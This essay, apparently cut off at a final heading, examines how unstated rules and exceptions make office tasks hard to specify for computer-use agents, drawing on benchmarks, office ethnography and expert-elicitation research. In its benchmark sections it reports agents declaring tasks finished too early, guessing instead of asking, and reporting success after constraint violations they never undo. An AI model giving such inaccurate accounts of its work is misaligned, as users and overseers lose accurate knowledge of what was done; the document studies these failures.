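# Specifying office tasks for computer-use agents: unstated rules, exceptions and teaching by demonstration

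## What computer-use agents are and what a task instruction leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. In principle it can operate any program that a person can, including old office software that has no programming interface. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as systems that carry out complex tasks on computers and phones from instructions in natural language. Commercial products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex now browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs for users.

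Much office work looks well suited to computer-use agents, but the instruction is a weak point. A clerk who has done a job for years applies rules that nobody mentions when handing the work over, along with exceptions that come up a few times a month. An agent typically gets a sentence or two. Specifying an office task for an agent means conveying those rules and exceptions through a written procedure, a recording of someone doing the job, an answer to a question the agent asks, or a correction afterwards.

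### The loop and the task

An agent works in a loop. The program around the AI model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model reasons about the image and returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing some text. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or reaches the step limit.

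According to Anthropic's guide for developers, *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the model receives a shrunken screenshot, say 1280 by 720 pixels, and returns the coordinates of a click in that image. The developer's code then multiplies the coordinates by the ratio between the real screen and the image. On a 1920 by 1080 screen the ratio is 1.5, so a click at (400, 300) lands at (600, 450). Shrinking the screenshot loses detail, so a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen comes out about 5 pixels wide, and the model may miss it.

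The same guide lists reasons why a model clicks the wrong element. One is that the developer wrote "click Submit" when the page has several such buttons. This instruction is underspecified because it fits several results, and the user would accept only some of them. Anthropic recommends adding the button's colour and its place on the form.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by a Tencent team on an agent of that name, writes a computer-use task as a pair:

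T = (x, E)

Here x is the task instruction, the request in words, and E is the environment, meaning a machine with its operating system, installed applications and the user's files. At each step the agent chooses its next response based on the latest screenshot, the instruction and a limited window of its own recent responses. A response may contain several actions, which run one after another, and the agent gets no new screenshot until all have finished. If an agent fills in a form and saves it in one response, it sees any warning only after the save.

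Once the agent stops, a verifier, which can be a program or a person, inspects the final state of the software and returns R = 1 for success or R = 0 for failure. The verifier has to inspect the software itself because the agent's record of screenshots and actions is not enough to establish whether the work is correct. The agent cannot see the verifier's list of conditions, so it must get each one from x, find it in E, or happen to assume it based on what it learned in training about how such work is usually done.

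### An invented example: 200 invoices

The following case is invented. A company receives 200 supplier invoices a month, and someone gives an agent this instruction:

> Enter the invoices in this folder into the payables system.

The payables system is the software in which the company records what it owes its suppliers. A trained employee doing this job would apply six rules:

1. An invoice dated in a closed month, one for which the accountants have already finished the books, gets the first day of the open month as its posting date.
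2. An invoice without a purchase order number goes to the department head's queue.
3. A credit note, with which a supplier takes back all or part of an earlier charge, goes in as a negative amount against the original invoice. Credit notes make up 2% of cases.
4. Supplier names follow the company's supplier register and not the letterhead on the invoice.
5. An amount above 10,000 needs the approval e-mail attached.
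6. Saving an invoice that exceeds a supplier's limit makes the software put that supplier on hold, which blocks its later invoices.

These are unstated rules, which are conditions that a correct result must meet but that the task instruction, here ten words long, does not mention. The credit note is also an edge case, an uncommon case where the usual steps give a wrong result. At 2% of entries, there are four credit notes a month. If an agent enters a credit note for 500 as an ordinary invoice, the books overstate what the company owes that supplier by 1,000, even if the other 196 entries are correct.

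An attentive agent could find traces of some of these rules in E. It could open the supplier register and notice that a name there differs from the letterhead, though it would still have to guess which one to use. If the payables system rejects a date in a closed month, the agent learns that the date is wrong but has to work out the right one. The supplier limit is harder to detect, because every field on the form can be correct when the agent saves it, and the problem appears only when a later invoice from the same supplier is rejected.

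### Macros and scripts

Office automation is much older than computer-use agents. A macro recorder stores a sequence of clicks and keystrokes and replays it. Robotic process automation, as Sager and colleagues describe it, uses scripted software robots to automate predefined workflows. Both need someone to set the steps in advance, and a moved button or an unexpected dialog box can break them. A computer-use agent chooses each action from the current screenshot, so it may cope with a moved button or an unfamiliar invoice layout.

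A script's rigidity is useful in one way, because a programmer who scripts the invoice job has to decide what goes into the date field in every case, and will sooner or later have to ask the accountants about closed months. The programmer may well forget the credit notes, and then the script will get them wrong every time. An agent can fill in a plausible date and continue without anyone having made these decisions.

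Worse, an agent may fill in the missing details differently from run to run. *UI-Mate* describes agents that, for this reason, succeed at a request once and then fail at what looks like the same request. Average success rates don't show this inconsistency. Suppose one agent gets each of ten tasks right half the time, and another always gets the same five right and the other five wrong. Both average 50%, but only the second has five tasks that a user can safely hand over.

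### OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

Many of the published figures on these agents come from the OSWorld family of benchmarks. The original OSWorld dates from 2024, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that it has 369 tasks across Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. A repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, followed in July 2025. According to gentic.news, a site that collects benchmark results, the repair fixed more than 300 bugs, which is a reason to be careful with earlier scores.

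The strongest agents score so high on this test that it has little room left to measure improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 83.4% on OSWorld for its successor, Claude Opus 5. On Dong's own benchmark, which checks more than 2,800 subgoals along the way rather than only the end state, Opus 5 scores 75.7%. But the OSWorld tasks are small; the median one takes a person about two minutes.

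XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong published *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder successor to *OSWorld*, in June 2026. Its 108 tasks have a median human working time of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent submits a reimbursement claim. It has to read the expense policy, find receipts in an e-mail account and charges in a bank account, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, and change its plan when a new e-mail arrives halfway through.

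OSWorld 2.0 has two kinds of score, and confusing them is seriously misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, defines the full-completion score (also called binary or strict) as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. It defines the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent satisfies per task. A task has about 27 checkpoints. In the June paper, the best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 had a full-completion score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

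In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 72.6% is not comparable with June's 20.6%, because it is a partial score and covers only the subset of tasks that run offline, as Steel, a site that tracks such results, points out. The comparable June figure is 54.8%, though even that comparison is rough because XLANG Lab's August release changed both the tasks and the grading.

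The table gives the highest scores listed in late November 2026, with the June result for reference. The scores come from Steel and from the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run with modified tasks and grading, listed by Steel |
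| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta), maximum effort | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort, another entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's own run, listed by Steel |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run on the offline subset, listed by Steel |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |

The two entries for Claude Opus 5 have the same label but differ by 13 points on full completion. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the gap, though the change of release in August may be one reason. A gap that large makes the exact ranking near the top hard to trust. I would conclude only that full completion for the leading agents has risen from about 20% of tasks in June to between 30% and 45%. Newer models may do better, but neither leaderboard yet had a row for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing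 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), or GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

### Why these scores say little about a one-line request

A fair benchmark must give agents enough information to find the right answer. For each OSWorld 2.0 task, two people independently did the work to check that the instruction and environment were sufficient. XLANG Lab removed tasks that remained ambiguous. If a task allowed too many valid outputs for the checks to cover, the lab tightened the instruction or dropped the task. These steps are sensible, but they filter out the kind of request that the invoice example illustrates.

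Some of the resulting instructions are very explicit, such as one that specifies the booking site, the hotel, the type of suite and the point at which the agent should stop. Others give as little detail as the invoice instruction, such as "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." In that task, though, the expense policy is already open on the screen when the agent starts. When the environment doesn't contain the missing facts, XLANG Lab supplies a simulated user, a model that has those facts and answers questions about them. The agent can therefore find out every rule that the verifier checks. But in a real payables office, the only person who knows the closed-month rule may be the one who used to do the job.

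The office also lacks a verifier. Whoever builds a benchmark task knows its rules and writes them into the checks. In the office, R exists only if someone who knows all six rules reviews the entries, and a manager who spot-checks ten of 200 invoices will most likely see no credit notes.

Agents often fail to use information even when it is within reach. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents did worst on tasks that depend on facts missing from the instruction. They guessed when they could have asked, dropped constraints and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from their own mistakes and repairing them. How an agent works also matters. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, programming interfaces and files, and it did worse when a constraint appeared only in the visible workflow. An agent that loads the invoices through an import file could miss a supplier-limit warning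 in the same way. These findings all concern models from before the summer of 2026, and those on working style come from one run per model, so it is uncertain how large each weakness is now.

Agents may be able to enter invoices despite their low completion scores. XLANG Lab deliberately left out tasks that, like the invoice job, are long only because they repeat the same steps. A single invoice is probably closer to the two-minute tasks of the original OSWorld, where the best agents pass more than 80%. Neither benchmark's scores show how an agent would treat the four credit notes.

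XLANG Lab sent people questionnaires asking for a task from their own work, its input files and the expected deliverable. Few of the answers became benchmark tasks, partly because respondents rarely took part in the follow-up needed to recover missing context. The paper gives no counts, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits *UI-Mate*'s explanation that requests are short because putting every choice into a prompt can take as much effort as doing the task by hand. That is a good reason to leave the rules out for a job that comes up once. But the invoices come back every month, 200 at a time, so an hour spent finding and writing down six rules would soon save more time than it took, provided the writer can recall them.

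## Where unstated rules and exceptions in office work come from

The clerk in the invoice example didn't learn all six rules at once, and a manager who wants to write them down won't find them all in one place. A colleague may know some of them. The supplier hold in rule 6 is a setting in the payables software, and possibly nobody still at the company remembers turning it on. It helps to sort the rules by where they can be found before collecting them, because each source has to be searched differently.

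### Four places to look

Local conventions are rules an office has settled on, though another office may do the opposite and also be right. Examples are rule 2 (invoices without a purchase order number), rule 4 (taking supplier names from the register) and rule 5 (approval for large amounts). The people who do the work know these rules, and the entries from earlier months show their results.

Automatic rules are actions that the software takes by itself when someone saves or changes a record. They are set in its configuration, which ordinary users often can't open. Rule 6 is automatic, and Rule 1 is partly automatic. The software may reject a date in a closed month, but the accountants chose the first day of the open month as the replacement.

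A third group consists of one person's history and preferences, such as the card she uses to book flights. None of the six rules belongs to this group, because they apply no matter who enters the invoices. But to follow rule 5, the agent has to find the approval e-mail, which is in a particular person's mailbox.

The last group is judgment about cases for which nobody has made a rule yet. Rule 3 is a convention for ordinary credit notes. It doesn't cover a credit note that names no invoice, or one that applies to three invoices. Someone has to work out what the books should show, and part of that skill is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words.

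| Group | Where to look | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Local convention | Colleagues, manuals, entries from earlier months | Rules 2, 3, 4 and 5; the choice of date in rule 1 |
| Automatic rules of the software | Configuration, the system's administrator, a record before and after a save | Rule 6; the refusal of a closed month in rule 1 |
| A person's history and preferences | Mail, calendar, bank records, old documents | The approval e-mail that rule 5 requires |
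| Judgment about unusual cases | The purpose of the procedure, the person entitled to decide | Credit notes that rule 3 doesn't fit |

The boundaries aren't firm. Once an office has handled the same odd case the same way three times, it has a convention, and an administrator may later build that convention into the software.

### A missing page in an accounting office

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) is the closest study of judgment in this kind of work. It follows a clerk and her supervisor in an accounting office that did almost the same job as the invented office, paying suppliers for several facilities of a large corporation. Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where designers of office software wanted to represent office procedures in a computer. She taped the pair's conversations in 1979 and transcribed them, rather than relying on interviews,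 because she wanted the order in which things actually happened, and people who describe their work afterwards make it sound more orderly than it was.

The procedure has seven steps. Copies of each purchase order go to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office, which keeps its copy in a temporary file. The receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive and sends accounting a copy of the marked list. When the invoice comes, the clerk matches it with the purchase order and the marked list and checks prices, quantities, tax and account numbers. If everything agrees, she starts the payment, and the papers end up in the paid file.

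A past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an order. The accounting office's copy of the order was missing. The receiving department's list showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the paid file contained invoices for only items 3 and 8. Six items therefore appeared unpaid, while the supplier claimed that the bill for items 6 and 7 was the only one outstanding.

The supervisor searched the history of payments to this supplier while the clerk went back over the papers on the desk. The clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was headed page 2, and that page 1 was missing. The tax on it, $117, was too high for item 8 alone, so it had to cover other goods. Two packing slips attached to the same papers listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5. The office had therefore already paid for those items, which were billed on the missing page, and the supplier was right. The supervisor told the clerk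 to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for a copy of page 1.

None of the seven steps mentions a missing page, a tax calculation used as a clue, or a bargain made over the phone. Rule 2 of the invoice example wouldn't have helped, since the clerk knew the order number and only the paper was missing. The two accountants also settled the payment before their file was complete and filled the gap afterwards. Suchman doesn't regard this as cheating. In her account, a procedure specifies what the finished records should show, and the staff work out how to produce them in each case. The accountants wanted the company to pay what it owed, and they wanted a stranger auditing the file to be able to see why it paid.

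Fikes and Henderson (1980), two colleagues at her centre who came to the question from artificial intelligence, had reached a similar view. They argued that office work differs in kind from a computer's execution of a procedure, because people often have to plan what to do from the goals of the task and an open-ended stock of knowledge about the world. If so, an agent needs the goals as well as the steps. An agent given only the seven steps would have stopped at the missing order, but the goal "Pay each debt once and leave a file that an auditor can follow" would have given it some basis for deciding whether to pay the overdue invoice.

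Suchman went further, concluding that trying to make procedures complete is an endless task and that full automation of such work is neither possible nor desirable. Her evidence for this is thin, since it consists of one episode that went wrong in one office, and she calls the study suggestive. She doesn't report how many invoices went through without trouble that month. Rouncefield, Hughes and colleagues (1994) also found local knowledge important to getting work done, in a quick ethnographic study of a small office, which makes it less likely that Suchman's office was unusual. How much this matters for automation depends on how often such cases come up.

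### How often the usual steps fail

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, counted exceptions in the handling of sales orders rather than invoices. They studied a Fortune 100 manufacturer of large electronic systems that processed about 100,000 orders a year, each with about 250 pieces of information. Software was supposed to do most of the work. It assigned each part of an order to a factory, checked that the parts fitted together and set a shipping date. A hundred employees called order processors checked the results.

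Strong and Miller define an exception as a case that the computer can't process correctly without manual intervention, so exceptions include more than mistakes. They interviewed managers, staff specialists and expert order processors, watched the work for eight days and used company reports that covered about 1,000 orders. They kept only the exceptions that affected more than 15% of orders or took more than five minutes each to handle, and found eight types.

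Every order needed at least one manual intervention, because the scheduling system assigned only a month and a person had to choose the week. A more significant problem was the assignment of parts to factories, which people had to correct in a quarter to a half of all orders. The system that made these assignments no longer matched the company's current rules, and it ignored the physical constraint that parts for the same cabinet have to come from the same factory. The order processors knew what kinds of mistakes it made and checked every line of every order for them. Rarer problems each affected only 1 or 2% of orders, but 1% of 100,000 orders a year is still 1,000 orders.

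After all this checking, 92% of orders had no remaining exceptions. The other 8%, about 8,000 a year, caused trouble later in the factory or at the customer's site, where some products didn't work because someone had configured them wrongly. Experienced people who knew what to look for still missed these exceptions, so a human clerk is an imperfect standard for judging an agent.

One of the eight types shows why asking for the written rule can mislead. Salespeople often phoned to get an order treated as a priority. Official policy was to treat all customers equally and process orders as they arrived. Strong and Miller report that in practice the order processors knew an undocumented list of important customers, and also considered the size of the order and their experience with the salesperson. A company can hardly put such a list into its procedures while its policy contradicts it. An agent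 that had only the manual would follow the policy and annoy the most valuable customers. A manager should decide whether the agent follows the list, and that decision has to be made when the task is written down.

The paper traces this sort of exception to conflicting goals in different departments. Sales wants its customers served first, manufacturing wants a steady plan, and the software usually reflects the goals of whichever side had more influence when the company built it. Other exceptions come from errors, or from rules that changed after the programmers had finished. Some cases are also so rare that programming them and keeping the program current may cost more than having a person handle them. An agent could make it worthwhile to automate these cases if writing a sentence of instructions is cheaper than changing the software, but somebody still has to know the case exists.

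The figures cover order fulfilment, not accounts payable, at a single company in the early 1990s. Purchasing has similar problems, though. *Case study on exceptions* (Saastamoinen, 1995) examined a factory's purchasing process in which unmatched invoices were among the exceptions. Strong and Miller's thresholds also exclude exceptions that are both uncommon and quick to fix, and a payables office probably has many of these. The credit notes in the example, at 2% of invoices, would be counted only if each took more than five minutes.

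### Rules that the software applies by itself

The order processors could see the factory assignments they had to correct. Automatic rules are harder to learn from experience because their effects may appear in a record that nobody has open. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this problem, built on a developer's copy of ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage staff accounts, equipment and support requests. The copy contains 55 active workflows and about 4,800 business rules. A business rule makes an immediate change in the database, such as setting one field according to the value of another. A workflow can run through several steps and parts of the system. In one example, an action that changed a support record led to 88 changes in four tables.

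Two workflows from the paper show how a correct action can have an unwanted result. Each user has a clearance level, and each piece of equipment requires a minimum level. If assigning equipment leaves a user with more than three pieces, the first workflow lowers that user's clearance by one level. When a user's clearance changes, the second workflow takes away any equipment that requires more than the new level.

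With invented numbers, the cascade goes like this:

1. User X has clearance 3 and holds laptops A, B and C. B requires level 3, the other two require level 2.
2. An agent has the job of giving X laptops D and E, both of which require level 3. It compares the levels, finds them equal and assigns D. The system reports success.
3. X now has four laptops, so the first workflow lowers X's clearance to 2.
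4. The change of clearance starts the second workflow, which removes B and D.
5. The agent, which has seen only the success message, assigns E. The system reports success again, although X's clearance is now too low for E.

The agent reports that X has received both laptops. In fact, X has lost D and B, and has E in breach of the clearance rule. The task never mentioned B.

The agents in this benchmark break rules they have been given. Each task comes with written constraints, such as a ban on giving equipment to a user whose clearance is too low, but the agents don't know that the software will change the clearance halfway through. A written procedure for the invoice job could have the same gap. Even if it included "don't let a supplier go on hold", the agent would still need to know that saving an invoice above the limit triggers the hold.

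Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 multi-step tasks of this kind, under two conditions. In one, the agent saw only the replies from the tools it called. In the other, it also received an audit log, a list of every change in the database with the old and the new value. The paper reports a plain success rate and a stricter one:

strict rate = (1/N) × Σ G × (1 − V)

N is the number of tasks. For each task, G is 1 if the agent reached the goal (or correctly identified the task as impossible), and V is 1 if it violated a constraint. A task therefore counts only if the agent reached the goal without violating a constraint.

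| Model | Goal met, tool replies only | Goal met without violation, tool replies only | Goal met, with audit log | Goal met without violation, with audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 19 of the 50 tasks and broke a constraint in 16 of those 19. Checking only whether the work was finished would have missed these violations. The log helped every model, but even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 29 tasks with it and broke a constraint in 14, so missing information explains only part of the failure. The agents lost track of which user held what after a series of changes, and they rarely tried to undo a violation. No model recognised any of the tasks that were impossible under the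 constraints, although the prompt told them to report such cases.

In a separate test that required no planning, the models read a record of actions that had broken a rule and had to name the rule and the action responsible. Their accuracy was 4% to about 6% with tool replies alone and 24% to 42% with the log. The models also did badly at predicting what an action would change. On average, only about a fifth of all the changes that were predicted or actually happened were in both lists.

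These scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers designed the tasks as traps. The 50 tasks are also less varied than they look, since they consist of ten templates in five variants each, and a difference of 2 points is a single task. The agents worked through programming tools, so they weren't computer-use agents in the strict sense, but screenshots wouldn't have shown the same changes either unless the agent happened to open the right record. The models date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

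Giving every agent an audit log is impractical, because the logs are slow and costly to keep and often need special access rights. The paper suggests that agents instead learn the hidden rules by trying actions and watching what happens. This is a reasonable way to find rule 6 in a test copy of the payables system, where the agent can save an invoice just above a supplier's limit and compare the supplier's record before and after. In the live system it would be reckless, because the same experiment would put a real supplier on hold.

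### Facts in a person's own records

Agents have done better where the missing fact is in material they can read. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a Linux desktop belonging to one fictional user, Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the television series *The Office*. Seventeen imitation web applications hold his records, including 2,398 e-mails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and 402 food deliveries. The records are consistent with one another. For example, a trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two bank charges, a calendar block, boarding passes and several messages.

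The 184 tasks are based on requests posted in the online community of OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. The researchers sifted through 2,749 requests and rewrote the suitable ones to fit the fictional user. Many tasks leave out information that a human assistant would be expected to look up. One asks whether the user can afford trips to both Jamaica and Barbados on his credit card, without giving the price of either trip or the card's balance. Eleven tasks, which the paper calls pattern inference, ask about a habit that no record states. For example, the agent has to work out from the user's orders how much he usually tips on food deliveries.

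A language model graded each run against a list of about 6.5 criteria per task by reviewing all the agent's actions and screenshots. Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion in 55.4% of tasks and had a partial score of 81.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second, meeting every criterion in 39.1% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 29.3%. The weakest of the six models, the small Qwen 3.5 9B, did so in 2.7%. Scores fell as the facts were spread across more applications, with Opus 4.6 completing 66% of tasks that involved one application and 36% of those with seven or more.

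Opus 4.6, the best model, answered nine of the eleven habit questions correctly (82%), well above its average and its 54% on simple lookups. The paper's conclusion lists this category, pattern inference, among the hardest. That may be true for the other models (GPT-5.5 got five of the eleven), but it doesn't fit Opus 4.6's result. With only eleven tasks and one run of each, the evidence for either view is weak.

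Jang and colleagues sorted the grader's explanations for failed criteria. In 354 cases the agent declared the task finished too early, in 323 it never opened an application it needed, and in only 31 it invented data about the user. An instruction that names the places to search might prevent some of the cases in which the agent never opened a needed application. In the invoice example, adding "the approval is in the department head's mailbox" could be enough.

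As with OSWorld 2.0, the researchers had checked that every answer could be found, but a real department head may approve an invoice in the corridor and leave no e-mail. Past records also don't show whether a habit is a rule. The tipping question asked what the user usually does, so if he usually tips 18%, that is the correct answer. Past entries in a payables system also show what someone usually did, and a year of them would include about 48 credit notes, enough for an agent to notice the negative amounts. But if the previous clerk had entered a dozen of them as ordinary invoices, the agent would find two habits and couldn't tell from the entries which one the accountants want.

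## How people learn unstated rules, and how to collect them from experts

A new clerk who found that old entries had been written in two different ways would ask the accountants which one they wanted. People learn most of an office's unstated rules this way, over months, from colleagues who are nearby when an odd case comes up. An agent may start with only its task instruction, so someone has to gather the rules in advance. Studies of experts suggest that even the best clerk, if asked to describe the job, would leave out a large part of it.

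### How newcomers learn

In 1989, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman published an influential account of such learning, which they called cognitive apprenticeship. An expert teaching someone to solve mathematical problems has to say their decisions aloud while working, because the learner can't see them the way an apprentice tailor can see what the master does with the cloth. The learner then tries real tasks while the expert watches, gives hints and takes over the hardest parts. The expert gradually withdraws this help as the learner improves. Learners also explain their own reasoning and compare it with the expert's.

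In invoice work, as in mathematics but not tailoring, much of the expert's reasoning is hidden from an observer. A newcomer watching the clerk sees her type the first of the month into the date field, but not that she first checked whether the books for the invoice's month were closed. He could easily conclude that every invoice gets that date.

Solved cases also help beginners. John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this in 1985 with pupils learning algebra. One group received problems in pairs, with the solution to the first of each pair written out, while the other group solved all of them. The pupils with worked examples got through the material faster, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Sweller and Cooper thought this was because beginners who are searching for a solution have little attention left to notice what kind of problem it is. The examples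 gave no clear advantage on problems with a different structure. If the same holds for invoices, solved examples of ordinary ones would probably not help a newcomer much with credit notes.

Supervised work on real cases fills such gaps slowly, because no one can schedule the exceptions. The invented office gets about one credit note a week. An exception that comes up once a year may not appear until after the supervisor has stopped checking.

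People also learn unstated rules by being corrected, but correction works less reliably than most people assume. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average recipient above about 66% of the people without feedback. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons (a later textbook, *Performance Management*, gives the share as 38%), and sampling error doesn't explain this. On average, the effect didn't depend on whether the feedback reported success or failure.

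Kluger and DeNisi (1998) later proposed in *Feedback Interventions* that feedback does harm when it draws attention to the person and away from the task. Praise and destructive criticism both had weaker effects than feedback without such personal cues. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, where people probably need it most, and more when it referred to a goal set beforehand. In the invoice office, "You were careless with the March invoices" would make the newcomer think about himself. "This is a credit note, so enter minus 500 against the January invoice" would keep his attention on the task and tell him the rule.

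Kluger and DeNisi's explanation concerns motivation rather than learning, so it bears only indirectly on how well a correction teaches a rule. They mention one relevant case, a pre-computer mechanical device that told students immediately whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. It improved learning in most subjects but reduced it in some, such as Russian vocabulary.

### Why experts leave steps out

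Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that we recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) summarise a more specific explanation from research on professional training in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. With years of practice, knowledge of how to do a task becomes automatic, and people lose conscious access to it. The clerk who checks for a closed month no longer experiences this as a decision, so she doesn't mention it when she describes her work.

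Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured such omissions among surgeons. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014), they filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through a cut in the front of the neck. To find what the lessons left out, they compared the transcripts with a full list of 46 steps. They drew up the list with three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for bringing out the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work.

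| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Left out, on average | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The surgeons did mention about half of the actions, but they explained how to carry them out only 13% of the time.

Later writers often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* presents this as typical of medical experts explaining a procedure to novices. The 2014 result agrees with that figure, but it comes from three surgeons, one operation and a list of only five decisions. Each surgeon mentioned one or two of the five. The comparison used transcripts, so a step that a surgeon showed but didn't mention presumably counted as left out.

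Another figure of about 70% measures something different. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found that cognitive task analysis gave a description of another emergency operation that was about 70% more complete. If a surgeon's own description covers 50 steps and the better one covers 85, the better one has 70% more steps, but the surgeon has left out 35 of 85, or 41%. I wouldn't apply any of these percentages to an invoice clerk, but it seems safe to expect that a willing expert's description will have large gaps, many of them where the expert makes decisions.

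Filling the gaps appears to help learners. Campbell and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same throat operation, merged their accounts and built a course from the result. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to this course or to the usual one, which had a lecture, a demonstration, guided practice and feedback. On a practical test, those who took the new course averaged 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for those who took the usual course. Scores on a written test did not differ significantly.

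Part of that advantage may come from the study's design. The scoring checklist was based on the same interviews as the new course, the instructor of the new course was one of the surgeons interviewed, and only his students had a written aid during practice. The students in the usual course may have known things that weren't on the checklist.

### Is the knowledge tacit, or did nobody ask?

Much of what people call tacit may be knowledge that nobody has asked for. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, the last of which covers this case. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a group whose norms keep changing, and people acquire it by taking part. Relational knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, perhaps because the person who has it doesn't realise others lack it.

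In *Hivemind*, a design for letting employees' AI assistants exchange what they know, Sundaresan (2026) argues that most unshared workplace knowledge stays unshared because people don't know who could use it, nothing prompts them to share it, and they have no time to write it down. Sundaresan draws this from earlier literature and doesn't measure it.

Later interviews with the surgeons provide a rough test of the objection. The three who had taught the operation mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps without help, then reached 31 when an interviewer prompted them. Prompting therefore recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps. Some of the remaining 15 may have been steps that a particular surgeon doesn't use.

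A much larger study approaches the question through people's choices. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether programmers merged a code change and how many votes a joke received. They then predicted the judgments with three kinds of model:

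- The verifiable model (V) uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change breaks an existing test.
- The articulable model (VA) adds criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applies to each text.
- The full model (VAT) also trains directly on the texts and the judgments, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

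The study scores each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over. A coin toss gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that words can capture is then

articulated share = (AUC of VA − 0.5) / (AUC of VAT − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the articulable model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. After subtracting 0.5 from each, the articulable model's score is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's. The remaining 43% is what the full model could predict but the written criteria couldn't.

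The share was at least 85% overall for coding, mathematics, law and journalism, although it was as low as 72% for individual coding tasks. It was between 61% and 85% for humour, fiction and academic peer review. Preferences were easier to put into words when experts picked a few winners than when a crowd voted, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, but they ruled out several other explanations, including too few criteria, badly worded criteria and models too weak to apply them.

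Algorithms found most of these criteria by searching past decisions, so nobody had to state them in an interview. The 85% is therefore an estimate of how much can be put into words after a thorough search, and an expert who is asked once will say less. Even so, the figure supports the objection for work like the invoice job. A few accountants set the six rules for reasons they could give, and a program could check most of the rules. I think the objection is weaker for cases like the missing page in Suchman's accounting office, where the two accountants had to notice that a tax amount was too high before they knew there was anything to ask about.

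### Collecting the rules

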